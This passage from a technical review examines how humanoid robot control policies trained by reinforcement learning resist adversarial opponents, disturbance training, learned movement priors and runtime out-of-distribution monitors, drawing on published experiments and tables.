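This arrangement creates its own distribution shift. The partner trains with the manipulator but then plays with the victim, and it could do badly just because the victim is unfamiliar. The manipulator could then succeed by making the partner incompetent instead of finding a real weakness in the victim. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues include a small share of games with the victim in the partner's training.

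In a zero-sum game, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training because hurting the victim is already rational, so it adds nothing to the runner's defence. It would be more useful in driving, where an ordinary adversary might learn to crash its own car. If crashing also lowers the adversary's own reward, the rationality condition should rule out many such attacks while still allowing awkward but plausible driving. Lauffer and colleagues report that their methods avoid self-sabotage and outperform existing ones in several cooperative games.

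### Comparing guarantees, computation and robot tests

| Method | Guarantee | Computation | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Average play approaches equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games if the best replies are exact | A best reply in every round | RoboSumo, and boxing humanoids with a neural version |
| Policy-space response oracles | Equilibrium if no possible policy improves on the mixtures, with no useful time limit | New training runs and more test games for every addition to the pools | Laser Tag, which has no robot bodies |
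| Liu and colleagues: min-oracle | Lowest possible exploitability on average, under the theorem's conditions | A full search for the worst opponent before each victim update | Kuhn Poker |
| Liu and colleagues: two-timescale | The same, with much smaller learning rates | Two policies training together | RoboSumo |
| PATROL | Approximate equilibrium if the pool contains the strongest opponents and the other assumptions hold | About 1.7 times as long as self-play in the two games above | Two-player humanoid games |
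| Rational Policy Gradient | Keeps adversaries rational if the partner learns a best reply to its manipulator | Extra policies, and gradients through other policies' updates | Cooperative games |

PATROL has the most relevant evidence for a two-player humanoid game, while the two-timescale algorithm has a clearer theorem and a simpler training procedure. We can't tell from their results which is more robust, because the experiments used different bodies, training lengths and attacks. A fair comparison would use each method to train a runner on You Shall Not Pass with the same amount of computation, then attack both trained runners with several methods, including adversaries that start lying on the floor.

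## Training robots to recover from disturbances and to stay within learned movements

Provoking a bad command from the runner's network helps an adversary only if the command makes the runner fall, so a runner that recovered from most bad steps would be harder for any opponent to beat. Roboticists also want robots that can recover, because real floors, motors and sensors never quite match the simulated ones. They have tried disturbing the robot during training and, more recently, restricting it to movements it already performs well.

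### Random physics and random pushes

The usual way to disturb a robot in training is domain randomisation. The designer lists the parts of the simulation that might be wrong, such as friction or the robot's mass, and chooses a range for each. The simulator draws new values at the start of every episode, and the policy learns to earn a high reward on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,V(\pi, \xi)\,\big].$$

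Here $\xi$ is the set of values drawn, and $V(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under those values. Designers often add pushes at random moments. Yin and colleagues, for example, trained their boxing humanoids with varied contact materials, varied torso centres of mass, and occasional pushes.

Pushing the robot during training puts it into states it seldom reaches in ordinary walking, such as a badly tilted torso, so the policy trains more on recovering from them.

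Because training maximises average reward, the policy can do badly in part of the range of conditions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports an example with Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A policy trained with randomised friction and mass (domain randomisation) averaged a reward of 3,864 over the same range of conditions it had trained on, while a policy trained without randomisation averaged 5,659. The first policy had learned to do well on slippery floors at the expense of all other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 times normal to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation did better than any other method they compared.

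Random pushes can also miss rare weaknesses. Suppose a robot falls only if a push comes from one of eight directions during one particular tenth of a second in a ten-second episode. With one randomly timed push per episode, this would happen about once in 800 episodes. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

### Learning where to push

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues treat every error in the simulation as an extra force on the robot. Instead of applying forces at random, they train a second policy to choose them and reward it for making the robot fail. The robot therefore practises on hard cases much more often than it would with random pushes. They report that the resulting controllers coped better with changed test conditions and depended less on their starting weights.

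*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same approach to small aircraft. PPO updates the controller while the adversary stays fixed, and then the two swap roles. This is another zero-sum game, but the adversary has no body of its own.

Training of this kind is often unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* cites earlier work that found instability even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the robot and produce overly aggressive disturbances. Liu and colleagues' two-timescale algorithm, however, makes the opponent learn faster on purpose. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrestler is limited by its body, whereas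 an adversary that applies strong enough forces can topple any robot, which then learns little from falling.

*Taming the Adversary* deals with this by measuring the damage relative to the size of the disturbance:

$$\frac{\sum_t c_t}{\sum_t \lVert w_t\rVert^2},$$

where $c_t$ is the robot's cost at step $t$ and $w_t$ is the disturbance. Doubling every disturbance multiplies the bottom of the fraction by four, so it benefits the adversary only if it does more than four times as much damage.

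The designer still has to decide what the adversary may do. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume someone has already chosen a sensible set of disturbances. If the set includes conditions that could never occur, the robot may spend its training preparing for them.

### Why one disturbing adversary is not enough

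To illustrate another problem, Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to push north at every step. It may then become unstable when the wind stops, and a wind from the south would be worse still. Adding random noise to the adversary's choices doesn't help much, because the robot learns that the gusts cancel out on average and never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction.

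They tested this on simulated robots by letting the adversary change each of the robot's commands, which ranged from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25 in either direction. After training several robots separately, each with one adversary, they swapped the adversaries. The robots did well against the adversaries they had trained with, but far worse against those from other runs. Lanctot and colleagues had found the same pattern among their Laser Tag players.

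Vinitsky and colleagues then trained each robot with several adversaries, choosing one at random for each episode. If the robot learns to cancel one adversary's pushes, another can gain by pushing in a different direction. Robots trained with three adversaries did about as well after a swap as before it.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the swapped adversaries had trained against other robots, not the one they were testing. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that these adversaries may also have been weak, but point to separate tests in which they changed the friction of different body parts. The table shows the average reward over eight such tests, with ten training runs for each method.

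| Robot | No disturbances | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries clearly helped Hopper and Half-Cheetah but made almost no difference to Ant. Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots, but it had an advantage because it was the only method trained on changes in friction and mass.

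Results on Hopper stopped improving after about three adversaries. The total amount of training was the same for every population size, so each adversary in a larger group got less. Czempin and Gleave later avoided this by giving every opponent full training.

### Attacks timed for a robot's weakest moments

Learned disturbances are also useful for testing a finished robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked walking controllers for four-legged robots with sequences of small disturbances. Even state-of-the-art controllers could fail badly, although controllers of this kind had coped well with sensor noise and shoves.

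Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, applied this idea to the Unitree G1 humanoid. Their method, SA2RT, trains an attacker that decides when to interfere as well as how. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R_t\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_t b_t,$$

where $\hat R_t$ rewards the attacker for making the robot unstable, $b_t$ is 1 if it interferes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the price of each interference. In training, they also subtract the robot's own expected reward, an objective they take from Guo and colleagues' work on adversarial opponents.

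In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can alter the robot's readings of its own body and of the terrain, its commands, the strength of its motors and the settings of the controller that drives its joints. Training starts with a robot that can already walk or copy recorded movements, then alternates between improving the attacker and improving the robot.

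The next table shows how often the robots succeeded in simulation. The random disturbances and the learned attacks changed the same things and had the same size limits.

| Disturbance in the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with SA2RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attack | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

The results in the middle column resemble the runner's results against random and trained blockers. In both cases, a policy that handles random interference well can fail almost completely against an adversary that has learned its weaknesses.

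The 95.7% is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new attacker against the finished robot or reused the one from its training. Reusing the old attacker would be a weaker test.

The real-robot results don't have this problem, because nobody was attacking the robot. Each policy had five groups of ten attempts on every type of terrain.

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with SA2RT |
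|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises from 65% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues call this 25-point increase a 40% improvement, measured relative to the lower figure. Fifty attempts can produce only even percentages, but half of the reported rates are odd, so the real counts must have been slightly different. The earlier version gives nearly the same rates from 20 attempts per terrain. In a 120-second dance, the robot trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the one trained with SA2RT finished.

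The timing of the attacker's interference during training seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker interfere at every step, the robot became too cautious and did worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with random disturbances. When they set the penalty $\lambda$ for interfering too high, the attacker rarely interfered and the robot learned little from it. In one simulated example, the attacker did nothing while a humanoid walked on flat ground, then interfered a few times as it reached some stairs, and the humanoid fell. This makes it more plausible that an opponent could win by causing one bad step.

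### A push compared with an opponent

If an opponent's pose changes the runner's command from a good command $a$ to a bad one, $a + \delta$, the immediate effect on the runner's body is the same as if an adversary had added $\delta$ to $a$. Training with disturbed commands should therefore help the runner recover from some of these mistakes.

But a network's mistakes could be much larger than the disturbances in training. On Vinitsky and colleagues' scale, a network could output −1 when it should output 1, an error of 2, while their adversary could change a command by at most 0.25.

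Recovery could also be harder against the adversarial blocker than after a push. A push need only make the readings from the robot's own body unusual, but a runner facing the blocker keeps observing the blocker's pose while it tries to regain its balance.

The walking policies that Zhang and colleagues trained receive the desired speed, the robot's own movements, its last command and 121 measurements of ground height, but no information about an opponent. Training against an attacker that corrupts these inputs can make the robot rely less on any single reading, but it can't teach the robot how to respond to another body. If such a policy later received an opponent's joint positions as extra inputs, it would have to learn how to use them, and it could learn the same bad responses as the runner.

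Disturbance training looks more promising against opponents that use physical contact, such as the blockers that trip the runner. Better balance should help against them even if the policy's responses to its opponent don't improve.

None of the experiments above measured how much disturbance training protects a robot against an adversarial opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues tested policies under disturbances and altered physics, and Zhang and colleagues tested a robot on its own. Yin and colleagues trained boxers with pushes and tested them against opponents, but did not compare them with boxers trained without pushes. Bansal and colleagues' wind experiment measured the reverse effect, whether training against opponents helps a robot resist pushes.

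A fairly simple experiment would be to train one runner with random pushes and another with learned disturbances, then freeze both and train new blockers against them. Repeating the games with the blocker hidden from the runner would help show whether any improvement comes from better balance or from better responses to the blocker.

### Restricting a boxer to learned movements

A confused network might do less damage if it could produce only sensible movements. RoboStriker, the boxing system that Yin and colleagues built for the Unitree G1, works roughly this way, although they designed it to make self-play easier to learn and not to defend against adversaries. The G1 has 29 powered joints, and most combinations of joint commands make it fall over. RoboStriker's fighting policy therefore chooses among learned movements and leaves the joint commands to another network. Training has four steps:

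1. **Copying human boxers.** Yin and colleagues recorded about 14 minutes of punches, defensive moves and footwork by professional boxers, then doubled the data by mirroring it. A tracking policy learns to reproduce these movements on the simulated robot. It receives the robot's own state and the next few target poses, and earns more reward the closer it gets to them.
2. **Compressing the movements.** An encoder network summarises what the tracking policy is about to do as a list of 32 numbers, $z$, scaled so that its length is always 1. A decoder network learns to turn $z$ and the current state of the robot's body into 29 joint commands. A further network learns which values of $z$ usually follow from a given body state.
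3. **Practising on a stationary target.** The fighting policy learns to hit an opponent that only stands still. At each step, it adjusts the value of $z$ that the body's state suggests. It also earns a reward for moving like the recorded boxers, as judged by a network trained to tell the two apart. This reward is a form of motion prior.
4. **Fighting another learner.** Both boxers then train by neural fictitious self-play. Each switches between a policy that PPO trains to win and the one that imitates its past choices. (The paper's formula gives the imitating policy 10% of the choices, while its step-by-step algorithm gives it 90%.)

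After the second step, the decoder's weights stay the same. If $x$ is the state of the boxer's own body and $y$ is what it observes of its opponent, its joint commands are

$$a = D\big(x,\; z(x, y)\big).$$

The opponent can affect the commands only through $z$. A strange pose might make the boxer choose the wrong punch or step, but the decoder should still carry it out in a way that suits the boxer's current balance.

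The boxer also observes very little of its opponent. Its input gives the positions of its own fists relative to the opponent's torso and of the opponent's fists relative to its own torso, but not the positions of the opponent's legs. An opponent therefore controls nine coordinates, three for the torso and six for the fists. This is far fewer than in Sumo Humans, which probably makes the boxer harder to confuse, but Lim and Soh's robots froze with only two such coordinates.

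### How well the restricted boxer fights

Yin and colleagues had RoboStriker box against policies trained in other ways. A boxer loses if any part of its body other than its feet touches the ground.

| Opponent | RoboStriker wins |
|---|---|
| Learned movements, trained against random past opponents | 68.52% |
| Learned movements, plain self-play against the latest opponent | 76.24% |
| RoboStriker without the motion prior | 82.41% |
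| Learned movements, trained against one fixed opponent | 84.47% |
| Direct control of the joints, with the motion prior | 92.50% |
| Learned movements, trained only on a stationary target | 95.38% |
| RoboStriker without practice on a stationary target | 98.50% |
| Direct control of the joints, without the motion prior | 100% |

Yin and colleagues averaged these rates over 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts. An earlier version of the paper gives most of the same figures but describes them as averages over 20 bouts. Twenty bouts could produce only multiples of 5%, so the later description is more plausible.

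The 92.50% result is the best evidence for restricting the movements. Both boxers had a reward for moving like a human, but only RoboStriker fought through the decoder. The comparison isn't perfect, because RoboStriker also used a better form of self-play. RoboStriker was much steadier than the boxer with direct control and no motion prior, too. On a measure that equals 1 when the robot is perfectly upright, it scored 0.942 and the other boxer scored 0.418. If each robot had leaned by a constant amount, those scores would correspond to tilts of about 14° and 56°. (The angles are calculated from the formula for the score.)

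The 95.38% result, however, shows that a policy can choose among learned movements and still lose nearly every bout when its opponent starts moving. The losing boxer used the same decoder and the same kind of motion prior as the winner, and differed mainly in having practised only against an opponent that stood still. Many of its losses may have come from punches it hadn't learned to avoid, so they aren't evidence that its network was confused. They do show that the decoder can't keep a boxer on its feet if the policy makes poor choices.

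Restricting a policy to learned movements might still fail for a few reasons. The decoder learned from a robot following recorded boxing, so a hard blow could put the body in a state that the decoder handles badly. Scaling the decoder's input $z$ to length 1 keeps it bounded, but some of the allowed values may not match any recorded movement. A policy that switched quickly between two good movements could also lose its balance.

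The restriction also has drawbacks. When Yin and colleagues reduced $z$ from 32 numbers to 8, the robot copied the recorded movements much less accurately, and the boxer won only 7.1% of bouts against the 32-number version. Increasing $z$ to 64 numbers made the copying slightly more accurate, but that boxer won only 39.2% of bouts against the 32-number version. A policy also can't use a defence that the decoder can't produce, even if it is the best answer to a strange opponent.

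### Opponents outside the learned movements

Yin and colleagues argue that their training approaches a Nash equilibrium. They assume that each boxer keeps finding a nearly best reply to its opponent's past play, but the humanoid games show that PPO can miss a much better reply for hundreds of millions of steps.

Even if the assumption holds, the equilibrium argument covers only opponents that fight through the same decoder. An opponent that controlled its joints directly could hold its fists or torso in positions that no recorded boxer used. As with retraining against known opponents, a boxer's worst result against the limited set may therefore be better than its worst result against all opponents with the same body.

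The win rates don't settle the matter either, because Yin and colleagues don't report training a new adversary against the finished boxer. They also ran the policies on two real G1 robots, using motion-capture cameras to track their relative positions. The robots stayed stable while exchanging punches, but Yin and colleagues give no win rates for these bouts.

A new adversary trained against RoboStriker can't win from the floor, because touching the ground loses the bout. If it started with random joint commands, it would probably spend most of its training learning to stand, and its failure would be weak evidence of RoboStriker's robustness. A better attacker could start with RoboStriker's own decoder and learn small corrections to the joint commands. It would then begin as a competent boxer and could gradually move outside the learned movements. Running the same attack with and without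 those corrections would show how much of RoboStriker's robustness depends on its opponent having the same restrictions.

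## Recognising unfamiliar states while the robot is running

The remedies so far all aim to improve the policy, through more practice or a safer set of movements. A developer can instead add a monitor, a separate program that checks at every step whether the situation resembles normal play and switches the robot to a safer behaviour if it doesn't. The runner seems a good candidate for a monitor, since it beats the adversary in 99% of games when it can't observe the adversary's position.

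The monitor needs a score that rises when something is unusual and a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. The robot also needs a fallback behaviour for when the alarm goes off.

### What the monitor scores

The simplest monitors score the observation. One standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, the squared distance from the average normal observation, adjusted for how much each reading usually varies:

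$$z_t \;=\; (x_t-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x_t-\mu).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of observations in normal play. A small change in a joint that hardly moves in normal play therefore raises the score a lot. A blocker should get a high score as soon as it lies down.

A developer can also score how unusual the activations of the victim's network are, as Gleave and colleagues did with recorded games. Inputs that the network ignores barely affect its later activations, so this score should be less sensitive to unusual inputs that can't change the robot's commands.

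A monitor can also score the errors of a learned dynamics model. The developer trains several networks on normal play to predict the next observation from the current observation and the robot's action. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare eight kinds of score, including this one:

$$z_t \;=\; \min_{m,k}\;\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ is the $k$-th prediction sampled from network $m$. The score is high only if every prediction was wrong. This can reveal a weakened motor even when each observation looks ordinary.

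For the runner, a new opponent also changes the dynamics. But a blocker lying still is easy to predict because it stays in the same place from one step to the next, so a dynamics model might miss it even though an observation score would detect it immediately.

### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer records normal play and chooses a score that normal play rarely exceeds. It has to be very rare, because the monitor checks hundreds of times per game. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a 500-step game of normal play averages $500 \times 0.01 = 5$ false alarms. If the steps were independent, 99.3% of normal games would contain at least one. Keeping false alarms to 1% of games would require a rate of about one in 50,000 steps. (This is arithmetic, not a measurement. Real scores change gradually, so false alarms tend to come in clusters and affect fewer games.)

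Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set the false-alarm rate per episode. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten values of each input and estimates how unusual they are. It then adds up the evidence over time:

$$S_t \;=\; \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the current score and $\bar A$ is its average in normal play. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One odd step has little effect, but a long run of slightly odd steps adds up. If a change raises the average score by $\delta$, detecting it takes roughly $\tau/\delta$ steps.

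Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. The true rate could be higher, because their published algorithm resets negative totals to zero when it runs but not when it sets the threshold.

Even 1% of games can be a lot if adversaries are rare. Suppose an adversary appears in one game in 100, and the monitor catches 95% of adversaries. In 10,000 games, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. (This is again arithmetic.)

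*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from held-out normal data. This limits false alarms without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Such guarantees generally require new normal data to resemble the held-out data, and data from a new but ordinary opponent may not.

### Detection rates and delays

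Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table compares AUROC with the average delay before the alarm. Mittag and colleagues tested a simulated lunar lander, and Nasvytis and colleagues tested simpler tasks, including a simulated robot arm.

| Task and change | Score | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
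|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, average over nine changes | Dynamics-model error | 0.87 | 272 |
| Lunar lander, average over nine changes | Statistics of recent values | 0.84 | 49 |
| Robot arm, large offset in its commands | Dynamics-model error | 0.98 | 192 |
| Robot arm, large offset in its commands | DEXTER | 0.66 | 66 |
| Robot arm, strong sensor noise becomes correlated over time | Dynamics-model error | 0.87 | 18 |
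| Robot arm, strong sensor noise becomes correlated over time | DEXTER | 0.97 | 12 |
| Pole balanced on a cart, large offset in its commands | Dynamics-model error | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pole balanced on a cart, large offset in its commands | DEXTER | 0.71 | 53 |

A missed change counts as a delay of 334 steps for the lander and about 200 for the other tasks. A good AUROC evidently doesn't guarantee a quick alarm. The dynamics model was slow in the lander tests because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal play, and most abnormal scores were higher than normal but below that maximum.

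Lowering the threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but also cause more false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of abnormal steps, the dynamics model also flagged 38% of normal steps on average, and no other detector did better. At that rate, 500 steps of normal play would produce about 190 false alarms.

Scores can also change over the course of a normal episode. Mittag and colleagues found that one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared late abnormal steps with early normal ones, but only 0.54 when they compared steps at the same point in the episode. Its scores mostly reflected how much of the episode had passed. A monitor for You Shall Not Pass could have the same problem, since the robots' positions depend on how far the game has progressed.

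*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average of the last ten values and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the others. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. On a simulated arm that pushes an object, the new detector's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.85. On five severe changes to the arm from the table, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.72, while the dynamics model reached at least 0.95 on four of them.

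DEEDEE and DEXTER both score each input separately and average the results. This could miss an opponent's unusual pose, because the pose affects only the inputs that describe the opponent, and normal readings from the robot's own body would dilute the score. Each joint angle in the pose may also be ordinary on its own, with only the combination unusual. A separate monitor that scores the opponent's joints together would probably work better.

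### Tests on the two-player robot games

None of those tests involved an opponent. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested step-by-step detection on two-player MuJoCo games, including You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans. Their monitor looks for backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with a policy so that it fails when it observes a trigger, in this case a particular sequence of moves by the opponent. The victims in the original experiments had no backdoor, and their weakness came from ordinary training.

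PolicyGuard first records 20,000 normal episodes and uses them to train a Gaussian process to predict an episode's final reward. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The monitor uses this uncertainty as its score because it is low for behavior that resembles the recordings and higher for behavior that doesn't. The model expects a complete episode, so PolicyGuard fills in the rest of the current one with the later part of a recorded episode. It repeats this with many recordings and averages the middle half of the resulting uncertainties.

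Guo and Huang's results are encouraging for a demanding test of early detection. The AUROC was about 0.90 in You Shall Not Pass, 0.88 in Sumo and 0.90 in a race between humanoids, but 0.77 in a race between ants. They used only the first four steps after the trigger, because a backdoored robot needs at least ten bad steps to fail in these games.

Detectors with a high AUROC can still miss most abnormal steps when the false-alarm rate is low enough to be usable. If normal and abnormal scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would, by calculation, catch about 30% of abnormal steps at a false-alarm rate of 1% per normal step, and about 1% of them at a rate of one in 50,000. Guo and Huang report alarm rates for two Atari games, where PolicyGuard caught 75% to 80% of abnormal steps and flagged about 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a 500-step game with no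 abnormal steps would average about 50 false alarms.

The adversarial blocker could be easier or harder to detect than a backdoor trigger. PolicyGuard scores the victim's actions as well as its observations, and the runner's first bad command may look much less unusual than the actions of a backdoored victim, which are designed to make it fail immediately. But the blocker stays on the floor for most of the game, which may make it easier to detect than triggers that last only 5 to 20 steps.

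### Hiding the opponent after an alarm

PolicyGuard does not include a fallback. The obvious one for the runner is to mask the blocker's position. Constant masking would lower the runner's win rate against the normal blocker by 31 percentage points, so the benefit depends on how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

If the monitor hid the blocker in 95% of games against the adversary and 1% of games against the normal blocker, the runner would win about 95% and 53% of all its games against them, respectively, compared with about 90% and 43% after mixed fine-tuning. However, a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of steps could cause at least one in almost every normal game. If the blocker then stayed hidden for the rest of the game, the runner could lose most of those 31 points.

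This calculation assumes that the runner does as well when the blocker is hidden partway through the game as when it is hidden from the start. If the switch comes late, the runner could already be off balance. Hiding the blocker only while the score is high would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but repeated switching could itself disturb the runner.

Masking is also a poor fallback for Sumo, where it barely helped the victim.

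### Stopping, balancing or changing policy

Stopping makes a runner lose a game, but outside games a robot can often stop with little harm, such as a late delivery. The stop can still fail if the robot begins it in mid-stride. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore frames the problem as whether a given stopping policy can bring the robot from its current state to a stable final pose without a fall or a forbidden collision.

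A robot can also switch to a simpler controller. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches a walking humanoid to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot can't recover, or when that prediction is very uncertain. This reduced failures at every level of disturbance, especially when the walking policy received noisy or missing sensor readings. If the balancing policy receives no information about an opponent, the opponent's strange pose can't distort its input, but the policy also can't move the robot out of the opponent's way.

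If the developer knows which opponents to expect, the fallback can be a policy trained for the current opponent. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) describes a method that detects when an opponent changes its policy and switches to the best response to the most likely new policy. The method assumes that the opponent chooses from a fixed set of known policies. Against a new adversary, it would pick a response to whichever known opponent seemed most similar, and that response might not help.

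### Whether the alarm comes in time

Monitors that predict falls avoid some false alarms because they respond to the risk of a fall rather than to how unusual a state is. A limp blocker looks unusual, but the runner beats it over 99% of the time, so there is no reason to switch. But a fall predictor may have little to detect until the runner has started to stumble.

Under the strongest pushes, the balancing monitor's confident predictions of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. *SafeFall* (2025) reports 0.41 seconds of warning, with false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of stable states. In two simpler versions of its predictor, longer warning came with more false alarms. One gave 0.18 seconds with 0.35% false alarms, and the other gave 1.22 seconds with 4.1%. *SafeFall* uses the warning to protect the robot's hardware during a fall, which may be possible even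 when it is too late to stay upright.

*Standing Tall* (2025) measures the recovery rate, which is the share of simulated robots that would otherwise have fallen but stay up after switching to a recovery controller. This is more useful than warning time alone, because half a second of warning may be enough for one controller but not for another.

Many of the general detectors would probably be too slow for a falling humanoid. DEXTER and DEEDEE use windows of ten steps, so a backdoored robot could already have failed by the time a window contains only abnormal steps. A monitor that scores the blocker's pose has a better chance of warning before the runner's first bad step.

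### New opponents and attackers that avoid detection

A monitor may also flag a new but ordinary opponent as an adversary, as the activations in Sumo Humans suggest. A developer could include many normal opponents when setting the threshold, but the monitor would then accept a wider range of behavior, possibly including some attacks.

An attacker can also stay closer to normal play, as the attacker with partial control did in Liu and colleagues' wrestling experiment. Smaller changes are usually harder to detect. When Mittag and colleagues reduced the severity of a change in the lander's physics from 0.8 to 0.1, the dynamics model's AUROC dropped from 0.93 to 0.61. Wu and colleagues' adversary gets extra reward for changing the victim's actions without changing the victim's observations much, so it might partly avoid an observation monitor without any modification.

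The fallback can also create a new weakness. If a strange pose makes the runner stop observing the blocker, a blocker could trigger the alarm with an odd movement and then play normally. The normal blocker wins 78% of games against a runner that can't observe it, not far below the original adversary's 86%. The blocker would have to trigger the alarm without losing its balance, but moving one arm strangely might be enough.

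For this reason, a fair test would freeze the policy, monitor and fallback together and train a new adversary against the combination. Guo and Huang ran a similar test for backdoors, designing planted actions that PolicyGuard would score as normal. The backdoor didn't work until they had poisoned more than 40% of the training, and by then the victim played worse in normal games and PolicyGuard's score had risen well above normal. An adversarial opponent doesn't need to poison the training, because the weakness it exploits is already in the policy.
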